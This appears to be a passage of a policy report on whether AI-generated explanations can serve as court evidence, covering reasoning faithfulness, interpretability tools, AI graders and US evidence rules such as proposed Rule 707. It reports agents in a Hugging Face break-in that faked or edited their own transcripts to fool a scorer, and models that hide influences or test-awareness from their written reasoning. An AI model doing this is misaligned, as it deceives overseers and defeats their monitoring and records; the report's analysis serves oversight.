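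Those two models are now old, and others do better. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement ranged from about 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a court that received only an agent's messages to its user could miss most of what the agent acknowledged in its reasoning. These percentages are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

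The difference between reporting 40% and 90% of real influences matters a great deal when an influence is missing from a log. Suppose there is an even chance that a document influenced an agent, and that the model never reports an influence that wasn't there. If the log doesn't list the document as an influence, that chance falls to about 9% for a model that reports 90% of real influences, but only to about 38% for one that reports 40%.

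Agents may be especially likely to leave out the influences that matter in court. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received clues to the user's own views, either in the user's message or through a tool, as if an agent had looked up the user's emails. Some clues stated the user's preference outright, and others left the model to infer it.

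When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. Every model recorded this 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the clue to that preference came through a tool, and also less often when it had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The researchers used AI to classify the texts, and a second AI classifier produced different absolute rates but the same main findings. An agent's activity logs are mostly material returned by tools, so an expert looking for what influenced the agent would be relying on its reasoning where it is least complete.

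Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but were still not entirely faithful.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. If an agent writes that it is going to look for stolen passwords and then does so, that is strong evidence of what it was doing. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in states that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that this system was not running at the time.

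Henry, who writes a personal blog, went through OpenAI's report and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and written reasoning, and on a message board the agents had used. According to the passages Henry quotes, the agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful fakery in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of it was small in scale, but METR could not rule out better attempts it had missed.

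Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### An explainer that sees only inputs and outputs

Courts will probably see this kind of explainer most often, because it needs no help from the developer. An expert could give a chatbot 500 X-rays, with the tuberculosis tool's score for each, and ask what the tool responds to.

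The chatbot might report that patients with shadows in their lungs usually scored higher. That could be true of the records and still be the wrong explanation for the scores. If most patients with shadows were too ill to leave their beds, they would have been X-rayed on portable machines. The tool could then be responding to the shadows or to the type of machine, and the records would fit either explanation equally well. Another 5,000 X-rays from the same hospital would not help. Someone would have to change one without the other, for example by covering the edge of each image and running the tool again.

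If the explaining AI can run the other system, it can test it, and its account may then rest on good evidence of cause and effect. It cannot do such tests with records alone. A court would therefore want to know whether the AI tested the system or only read about it. The explanation may not make this clear, since an AI could write "The tool responds mainly to shadows" in either case.

Investigators can run tests only if the right version of the system is available. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. So nobody could put the model back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaved differently. Even if investigators had the model, one rerun would prove little, because an agent may act differently each time. They would have to run it many times with and without the change and compare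 how often it tried to escape.

### Turning internal activity into text

While a language model works, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have built tools that describe these lists in ordinary language. The descriptions could in principle reveal things that the model never wrote down.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool from Anthropic. It consists of two language models. The first reads a list of activations and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards them when the rebuilt list is close to the original, because a description that preserves the information should make the numbers easier to recover.

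Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. A lawyer might want this kind of evidence in a case about an agent's conduct, where it could matter whether the agent had detected that it was outside its test environment.

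But the training rewards descriptions for helping the other part rebuild the numbers, and does not directly reward them for being faithful or even for making sense to people. In principle, the two parts could come to use a phrase in a sense that no human reader would guess, and the descriptions could include false details that don't interfere with the rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative on average during training, which is encouraging, but a court would usually care about a single description.

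An accurate description can also be misleading about causes. The tool can show that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from the conversation. In a discrimination case, that would be evidence that the model had the information, but not that the information changed its answer. To establish that, an expert would need to alter the information and see whether the answer changed.

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of the company's monitors for its deployed models, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work to safety research that can produce useful results sooner. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

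A tool that is good enough for monitoring may not be good enough for a trial. A company can investigate each alert and dismiss the false ones, so a monitor that is often right saves it a lot of work. But a jury that has to decide what an agent registered at one moment in July may have only one description and no way to tell whether it is accurate.

### Can another AI check the explanation?

When people cannot check an explanation themselves, they could ask another AI to check it. Developers already use models to grade other models' answers. Researchers call these models AI judges, but this report calls them graders to avoid confusion with judges in court.

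AI graders can be misled by plausible explanations too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each model was given an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, and had to decide whether a proposed answer to a question about it was correct. In some versions the answer came with a supporting explanation, and in others an AI argued for the answer using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

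| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary explanation made graders about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer, the same drop that deliberate persuasion caused. The graders also accepted more correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. They had become more willing to accept any answer, but not noticeably better or worse at telling right from wrong. A company that advertised only a grader's overall accuracy would hide this change, which matters in court because the answer at issue is likely to be one that somebody has good reason to dispute.

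The questions were hard, which partly explains why the graders missed so many wrong answers even without an explanation. But on easier questions, which the graders could answer themselves 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Two graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although GPT-5.6 Luna was misled on a separate set of images. A face match is also a visual question, so a grader that sees the two photographs along with a fluent paragraph about the shape of the defendant's brow might be misled in the same way.

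Graders can also give unfaithful explanations. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open-weight models to choose the better of two summaries and explain why. In most tests, the summaries had the same meaning but different wording, and only the labels changed. A label might attribute a summary to a language model or to older software.

When the models were shown the correct labels after judging with swapped ones, they changed their verdicts about 76% to 85% of the time. Even when a misleading label did not change the verdict, it often changed the reasons. One model's explanations used language that fitted the label in about 43% of such cases, another's in 25% to 35%, and the other three models' in 10% or fewer. Tapwal and colleagues call this rationalisation, because the models appear to fit reasons to a label instead of reporting what they found in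 the text. They give no margins of error, and models of this size are much weaker than current commercial ones. Still, the result suggests that if a grader is told an explanation came from a court-appointed expert, it may find merits in it that it would not have found under a different label.

Asking a grader to repeat its work will not expose this kind of bias, because the grader can make the same mistake each time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two graders in commercial use that gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, yet clearly favoured answers because of their position on the page.

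A grader's usefulness also depends on the question it is asked. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan because the applicant has a low income and a recent default. "Your income is too low" is a true reason, but a higher income alone would not get the loan approved. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three graders mark explanations of refusals made for several reasons. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the graders gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of the explanations. These marks were little help in identifying which explanations would lead to approval if someone acted on them. When one explanation would and another wouldn't, GPT-6 Luna's marks favoured the one that would about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

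When the researchers asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would reverse the refusal, GPT-6 Luna got 97% of the comparisons right, and the weakest of the three graders got 67%. Instead of asking whether an explanation of a face match is correct, it may therefore be much better to ask whether the software would still have chosen the man without the beard. That question has a definite answer, which an expert with access to the software could check.

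### Why two models miss the same errors

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If each model is wrong about a share p of claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about the same claim is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The p² term is the overlap we would expect if the errors were independent, and the rest is the extra overlap. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the result is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064. In 1,000 claims, the first model makes 100 errors, and the second repeats 64 of them and catches only 36.

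Now suppose each claim is either true or false, and the two models agree about one of them. If their errors were independent, their agreement would lower the chance that they are wrong from 10% to about 1%. With a correlation of 0.6, it lowers the chance only to about 7%.

The correlation of 0.6 is high, but within the range that studies have measured. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine graders from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between pairs averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found averages of 0.46 on a mixture of test questions and 0.38 on a harder set. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a lower average,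 0.25, in the text answers of 15 open-weight models judging whether claims were true.

| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Errors the second model misses, if each is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent errors | 10% |
| 0.25 | Average in Gorbett and colleagues | 33% |
| 0.39 | Average in Kohli | 45% |
| 0.46 | Higher average in Chen | 51% |
| 0.60 | Most similar pair in Kohli | 64% |

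The last column is only an illustration, because the models in these studies did not have error rates of exactly 10%. Kohli's graders, for example, disagreed with the human majority on about a third of the questions.

Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. By a standard formula, n models with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. For Kohli's nine graders, whose average correlation was 0.39, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. If an expert told a jury that nine such AI systems had confirmed an explanation, their agreement would be worth only a little more than two independent confirmations.

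Using models from different companies may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal activity instead of their text, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered more than who had made them.

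Better models are not necessarily more independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

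These studies used test questions with known answers, not explanations of AI evidence. The overlap could be smaller when a dispute depends on a figure in an expert's report, which either model can look up, and could well be larger when neither has access to the answer. For example, two chatbots that don't know why a program chose the defendant's face may offer the same plausible guess, because they have probably learned from similar articles about face recognition.

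### Do models favour their own answers?

A grader may also be too generous to answers that it or a related model wrote. Gorbett and colleagues cite 2024 research by Panickssery and colleagues showing that graders prefer their own text. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, then compared the results with those from the true key. The grader's answers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

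An AI grader can favor a model that shares its mistakes even if it has no preference for a familiar style. A grader that relies on its own answers will mark the same wrong answers as right. It will also mark down a better model for correct answers that differ from its own. So if a court used an old, cheap model to check a newer one, it might receive a list of "errors" that were really the old model's mistakes.

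Self-preference does not appear in every task. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, excluding the explanations each grader had written barely changed how well its scores identified useful explanations. Three graders are too few to settle the matter, and a court would need evidence about the particular grader and task.

### When a party to the case made the explainer

Besides sharing errors with the model it explains, an AI tool may come from a company with an interest in the result. In a lawsuit against an AI company, the company's own tools may be the best available means of explaining its model, because the company holds the activations, the old versions and the staff who know how to interpret them. Both parts of Anthropic's tool for describing activations begin as copies of the model they describe, so a description of a Claude model would come from a modified Claude.

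The company could influence the account without falsifying anything. It could run the tool on a hundred moments in an agent's activity and show the court only the five that looked most innocent. It could also write the hidden instructions that the explainer follows. In experiments by Gema and colleagues, changing the standing instructions altered how often models recorded the influence of a user's preferences, sometimes for the worse. The other side's expert might see an accurate explanation without knowing which instructions or results were missing.

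An interested party can still tell the truth, and AI companies have published findings that hurt them. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that the reasoning of their newer models was harder to monitor. Some disclosures could help either side in a case. When OpenAI said that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face break-in, it admitted that the monitoring was not running at the time, which could help California's case. The statement also suggests that the company has since fixed the problem, which could help OpenAI. A factfinder would have to take the company's word for the fix unless someone outside the company had tested the monitoring on the original transcripts.

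Using an explainer from another company would remove OpenAI's direct interest, but the other company may be a competitor that would benefit if OpenAI lost. That explainer could read the transcripts that OpenAI handed over, but it could not examine activations that OpenAI had not shared or had never recorded. If the main model from the break-in remains unavailable, OpenAI's own tools could not examine it either. Both sides could then argue only over what the agents wrote, including the transcripts that some of them had altered.

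## How does the law treat a machine that explains?

Suppose a party in a lawsuit over an AI agent's conduct gives 1,300 transcripts of the agent's activity to another AI system, which produces a ten-page account of what the agent did and why. No federal rule of evidence in the United States deals specifically with AI explanations, so the judge has to fit the account into an existing category. Depending on the category, the party may have to show that the account is reliable, or only that it would help jurors follow the case.

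### One document, four labels

| Label | What the party must show | Can jurors take it into deliberations? | Who can be questioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an expert's opinion (Rule 702) | The opinion is more likely than not reliable | Usually not, because they hear it as testimony | The expert |
| Illustrative aid (Rule 107) | The risk of misleading or confusing jurors does not substantially outweigh its help | No, unless all parties agree or the judge finds good cause | The witness who uses it, or nobody if a lawyer uses it in argument |
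| Summary of voluminous records (Rule 1006) | The records are too bulky to examine conveniently in court, and the other side has had access to them | Usually yes, as an exhibit | Usually whoever prepared the summary, though the rule names nobody |
| Evidence in its own right | It is relevant and authentic | Usually yes, as an exhibit | Perhaps only the person who ran the AI system |

An expert who uses the ten-page account must be able to defend the resulting opinion under Rule 702. Rule 703 lets experts rely on material that would be inadmissible by itself if others in their field would reasonably rely on it. But the party calling the expert can normally show such material to the jury only if its value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. The account would therefore probably stay in the expert's files, though the other side could ask about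 it.

Rule 107 took effect in December 2024 and covers diagrams, animations and other aids that help people understand evidence or argument. An aid is not evidence, but it must go into the trial record where practicable so that an appeals court can see it. The judge weighs how much the aid helps comprehension against dangers such as misleading the jury. As the experiments on false understanding showed, a judge who finds the account clear still knows very little about whether it would help jurors understand the agent better.

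Rule 1006 covers summaries that prove what a large body of records contains. "The agent opened the password file 14 times" reports the contents of the transcripts, and anyone with access to them can check the count. "The agent was trying to escape" is an interpretation, which normally needs an expert. An AI account could easily mix the two in one paragraph, so a judge may have to go through it line by line. The other side must have a reasonable opportunity to examine the originals, but the Australian dispute over 7,600 documents showed that access is of limited use to a party without time to check them.

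Rule 403 applies in addition to these tests and lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value. The word "substantially" favours letting evidence in. Even so, a judge could sensibly admit a face match and exclude an AI system's account of why the software made it. Testers can measure how often the software matches the wrong person, but they usually have no known correct reasons to check the account against.

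These differences give lawyers an incentive to choose the least demanding label. A party that can't prove the AI's account is reliable might show it on a screen as an illustrative aid while its expert testifies. The judge would tell jurors that the account is not evidence, but they would still have read it. To prevent this, the judge could require the expert to adopt each statement in the account as their own opinion and answer questions about it.

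State courts have their own rules, though many copy the federal ones. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2025) for its evidence committee listed Rules 107 and 1006 for discussion, along with proposed federal Rule 707 on AI evidence.

### The rise and stall of Rule 707

Rule 707 was supposed to deal with AI output that reaches the jury without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of a face-recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly cover this witness. Sometimes a party needs no witness at all, because under Rule 902(13) a written certificate can establish that computer output is authentic, though not that it is correct.

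Minutes attached to the report show how little can separate a copy of data from an opinion about it. Police use Cellebrite's tools to copy the contents of phones. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that a plain copy may need no expert. If someone then feeds the data into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the result is closer to an opinion. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised on the rule from the beginning, said that under current law a judge could admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

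The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) published a first version of the rule for comment in August 2025. This version applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, and exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

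Critics objected to the rule for different reasons. The Department of Justice wrote that it was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise and limited government, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial. Many others thought "machine-generated" was far too broad, since it might cover emails and faxes. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) urged the committee to write separate standards for machine opinions instead of borrowing language designed for human experts. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, thought that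 would be unworkable, because AI output would then face one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department called it anticipatory, and argued that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Owens replied that federal defenders are already seeing AI evidence of this kind. The committee had a survey of 931 federal judges about deepfakes, in which only 15 had seen a party challenge evidence as a deepfake, but it did not measure how often courts admit AI output without an expert. Published rulings are a poor measure too, because if a defence lawyer does not recognise the problem and object, the judge has nothing to rule on.

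On 7 May 2026 the committee looked at three revised versions. One required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable. Another usually required an expert but allowed exceptions. The strictest also required an expert at trial, so that the other side would always have someone to cross-examine. Members preferred the version with exceptions, but it differed so much from the published text that it would have needed a new round of public comment. The committee decided to consult specialists before asking for one. The U.S. Courts notice of proposals published that August lists only two evidence rules, 104 and 902.

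In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, describes the purpose of the October consultation as deciding whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images.

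According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. It has run into concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Even if the committee revives the rule, it will take years; in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away. Until then, a party facing AI output without an expert has to rely on the existing rules and a judge willing to apply them strictly.

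### What the redraft would require

The May redraft is still the best guide to how the committee thinks courts should handle AI output. It would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and Rule 702 would have covered the same statement from a person. The party would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements, on helpfulness, data, methods and the application of those methods to the case, and give the other side fair notice.

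The main change is in how the party shows this. Ordinarily it would have to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof about the data, methods and application, such as convincing validation tests. Roth noted that "provide" need not mean "call to testify", because judges already accept experts' sworn statements at hearings on reliability. An expert might therefore persuade the judge before trial without ever appearing in front of the jury.

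Under the committee's draft note, judges should consider whether the training data represents the people involved in the case and whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions. They should also ask what records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have had access to the system. The other side should receive information comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. A judge who asked these questions about the invented face-recognition report on well-lit photographs would quickly learn that nobody had tested the software on night-time images.

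The committee thinks judges should usually exclude an AI system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the party offering the result could overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by producing studies that show a low error rate. This exception is sensible because many reliable tools are hard to explain, and a low error rate is better evidence of accuracy than a plausible account of how the tool works.

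The exception is less useful for an AI explainer. Researchers can test a face-recognition program on thousands of photographs of known people, but they rarely know the true reason for a match, so they cannot calculate how often an explainer gets the reason right. The demand for an explanation could even make matters worse if a party with an opaque system asks a chatbot to explain it and gives the result to an expert, who repeats it to the judge. Rule 702 should apply to the expert's reliance on AI, but it will protect the court only if somebody asks where the explanation came from.

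It's also unclear whether the redraft would cover AI explanations. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", a phrase that Congress wrote in 2020, before chatbots became popular. A summary of an agent's logs is not obviously any of these. One could argue that the redraft still covers it, either because a language model predicts each word it writes or because the definition includes any system that can make predictions, even if it was doing something else this time. The companion draft on deepfakes has a different definition that expressly includes text. If the committee returns to the project, it could avoid the argument by adding text and other generated content to Rule 707's definition.

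An exemption would cover facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps. Shapiro objected that the exemption was too subjective to protect established technology. Roth expected some uncertainty at first, but thought courts would come to agree on which tools qualify.

### Can an AI system vouch for itself?

Some commenters on Rule 707 argued that AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make an expert requirement outdated. Others wanted an expert in every case. The redraft presumes that an expert is necessary but allows other proof. Capra thought technical progress might make experts less necessary for some kinds of output.

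"A machine that explains" could describe two very different things. One is a machine that tests itself against known answers. A breath-testing machine can check itself against a sample with a known alcohol level before each test. A face-recognition program could likewise search for a few hundred people whose identities are known, using images of the same quality as the one in the case, and report its errors. This would be valuable evidence, because the right answers come from outside the system. An expert might add little beyond saying whether the test images were a fair comparison.

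An AI system could also report a confidence level for each answer. Suppose it reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 face matches. If about 950 of them turn out to be right, its confidence figures deserve some trust in similar cases. This check also requires someone to know the right answers. If the system instead gave 1,000 explanations of why a program chose those faces, there might be nobody who knew which were right. The 95% figure would then be an unverified claim, like Copilot's remarks about its own reliability in *Matter of Weber*.

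A second AI system would not solve the problem either, since models often make the same mistakes as each other. The case for requiring an expert is therefore stronger for explanations than for matches, and "exceptional circumstances" should seldom include an AI system's opinion of its own reasoning. Requiring an expert would not help a party who cannot afford one, but it would put the cost on whoever wants the jury to hear the AI evidence, usually the prosecution in a criminal case.

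### A witness that nobody can cross-examine

When an expert overstates a result, the other side can ask how many night-time images the expert tested. The committee acknowledges in its draft note that jurors may find AI output harder to discount because nobody can cross-examine it. It therefore suggests that judges consider a limiting instruction telling jurors that "machine-generated evidence is subject to error" and that they should not assume evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine".

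This wording is only a suggestion in a note, so even if the rule passed, a judge could decline to use it. It is also very general. It would not tell jurors that the software's tests used well-lit photographs, or that an explanation of the match might be plausible without being faithful. (The next section looks at whether such instructions work.)

A lawyer can question a chatbot, but the exchange could look like cross-examination while providing very little of its benefit. If asked "Why did you leave out the night-time images?", the chatbot would write new text, which might not describe how it produced the earlier answer. It would not be under oath, could not be punished for lying and might agree with whatever the lawyer suggested.

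There are better substitutes. In *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal, Roth argued that courts should develop tools suited to machines, including access to them before trial and disclosure of their earlier outputs. The committee's note also mentions challenging an output with contradictory evidence or with the system's own inconsistent results. The defence may learn more from running the face-recognition software with the defendant's beard edited out than from questioning a human witness for an hour. These methods require access to the right version of the system and somebody who knows how to test it, and many defendants have neither.

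### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks courts already have a suitable rule, the one against hearsay. In the abstract of his forthcoming article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. If the officer attributed the same conclusion to a neighbour, the defence would object that it was hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies.

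Federal Rule 801 limits hearsay to statements by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a pin on a Google Earth map was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically. Bellin would extend the definition to include statements by AI. He stresses that judges would still admit some of them, using the hearsay exceptions to decide which.

Bellin's approach would help a party without an expert. A party opposing AI output now has to explain why a system it may know nothing about is unreliable. Under Bellin's approach, its lawyer could simply object that the output is hearsay, which every trial lawyer knows how to do, and the other side would have to find an exception.

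Furman's report gives a reason to doubt that the hearsay rule fits AI. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and no one can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin could fairly reply that the rule also applies when cross-examination is impossible. If a neighbour makes an accusation and then dies, the accusation is inadmissible unless an exception applies.

The exceptions to the hearsay rule are a bigger difficulty, because many of them rest on ideas about human behaviour. Courts admit some statements made in the shock of an event, on the theory that the speaker had no time to invent a lie, and some statements that damage the speaker's own interests. A chatbot's answer has no such guarantee of sincerity. The exception for business records might let in too much. If a hospital's AI tool writes an explanation every time it flags an X-ray, the hospital could argue that these are routine records.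 The judge could still exclude them if the other side showed that they were untrustworthy, but that would put the burden of proof back on the party least able to meet it.

A company's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them, and this includes statements by its employees and agents about their work. In a suit against OpenAI, California might argue that the written reasoning of an OpenAI agent counts as the company's own statement. A court might well disagree, because in law an "agent" is someone who acts on another's behalf, not a kind of software.

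Bellin's proposal would also leave courts to work out how to distinguish AI from ordinary software, as Rule 707 would. It would do little about experts who rely on AI, because Rule 703 already lets them rely on hearsay. That limit is deliberate, since Bellin thinks the existing rules on experts are adequate. According to the abstract, Rule 707 did not survive public comment. This is true of the published version, but the committee kept the redraft under study.

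### The right to confront an accuser

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. This right covers "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those made mainly to provide evidence for a prosecution. The right doesn't apply in civil cases, so it would not affect California's suit against OpenAI.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic analyst tested suspected drugs and then left the state's laboratory. An analyst who had not done the tests testified from her notes and report, and gave his own opinion that the substances were illegal drugs. Arizona's courts allowed this on the theory that her statements only showed the basis for his opinion. The Supreme Court rejected that theory, holding that when an absent analyst's statement supports the expert's opinion only if it is true, the prosecution is offering it for its truth. The Court left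 the Arizona courts to decide whether her records were testimonial.

Judges disagree about what *Smith* prohibits. According to Furman, most lower courts that have considered the question seem to think it bars experts from relying on a testimonial report at all, while others think it bars them only from telling the jury what the report says. The stricter reading would conflict with ordinary practice under Rule 703. The committee has postponed any change to that rule because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the issue fairly soon.

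If an AI system, rather than a departed colleague, had interpreted the laboratory data, the usual view is that the defendant would have no right to confront it, because a machine is not a witness. New York's highest court took this view in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the DNA software case. It reasoned that nobody can cross-examine source code, and the software's developer had testified and answered questions. This view gives prosecutors an uncomfortable incentive. A prosecutor who can't use an absent analyst's conclusions might prefer to have AI write them, because the defendant could not then object that a human witness was absent.

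One reply is that the constitutional right of confrontation applies only to people. A machine cannot take an oath, feel the pressure of a courtroom or decide to tell the truth, so putting it on the stand would achieve nothing. On this view, courts should deal with unreliable software under Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. The argument is weaker when the output reaches the jury without an expert, because there may then be no requirement to show that it is reliable.

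Defendants can also argue that a machine's output may still contain statements made by people. If an AI summary reports that "the sample tested positive" based on an absent analyst's notes, the statement is still hers. Rewording by an AI system should not remove the defendant's right to question her. The argument is harder to make when the AI combines several people's notes with its own inferences, because it is hard to tell which parts of the summary came from whom. Courts could require the prosecution to produce the source notes, so that the defence at least knows whom to ask for.

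In a 2011 case about a blood-alcohol report, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Supreme Court was not deciding what happens when the prosecution offers only raw results from a machine. A fluent account of what data means is very different from the raw data itself. If the Court ever recognises a right to test a machine's account, that right would probably need to include access to the system for testing to be useful, because questioning the machine in court would achieve little.

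### When a judge or juror asks a chatbot

These rules apply only when a party openly offers the explanation, so they don't cover a judge or juror who privately asks a chatbot about the evidence.

The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, on which most states base their own codes, bars judges from investigating the facts of a case independently. They may consider only the evidence and any facts suitable for judicial notice, and the ban covers electronic sources. The association's ethics committee said in 2017 that judges may go online to learn about a subject in general, but not to gather facts they must decide in the case. A judge could probably ask a chatbot, as they could a technical advisor, what a false match rate is, but not whether the software used in the case would misread a blurred picture of the defendant.

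A judge who uses a chatbot to clarify evidence can do outside research without meaning to. If the judge pastes in an expert's report and asks for a clearer version, the chatbot may add a fact that was not in the report without marking it as new. A judge can take judicial notice of an outside fact if it is beyond reasonable dispute, but the parties are entitled to be heard on whether doing so is proper.

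Some judges have openly looked things up. In *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015), an appeal by a prisoner who had no lawyer or medical expert, Judge Richard Posner consulted medical websites about when patients should take a heartburn drug. He thought it would be unfair to ignore easily available information when one side could not supply it. Judge David Hamilton dissented, arguing that an appeals court should not decide a case on its own factual research. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a hot car would harm it, and discussed the answer in a dissent as a clue to what is common knowledge.

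Posner's argument will appeal to anyone who worries about defendants without experts. Readers of his opinion could also look up his sources and criticise them, a safeguard that private use lacks. Still, publication comes too late for the parties to affect the ruling. If a judge wants a chatbot's help with a disputed fact, it would be fairer to give both sides the question and the answer before ruling and invite them to reply.

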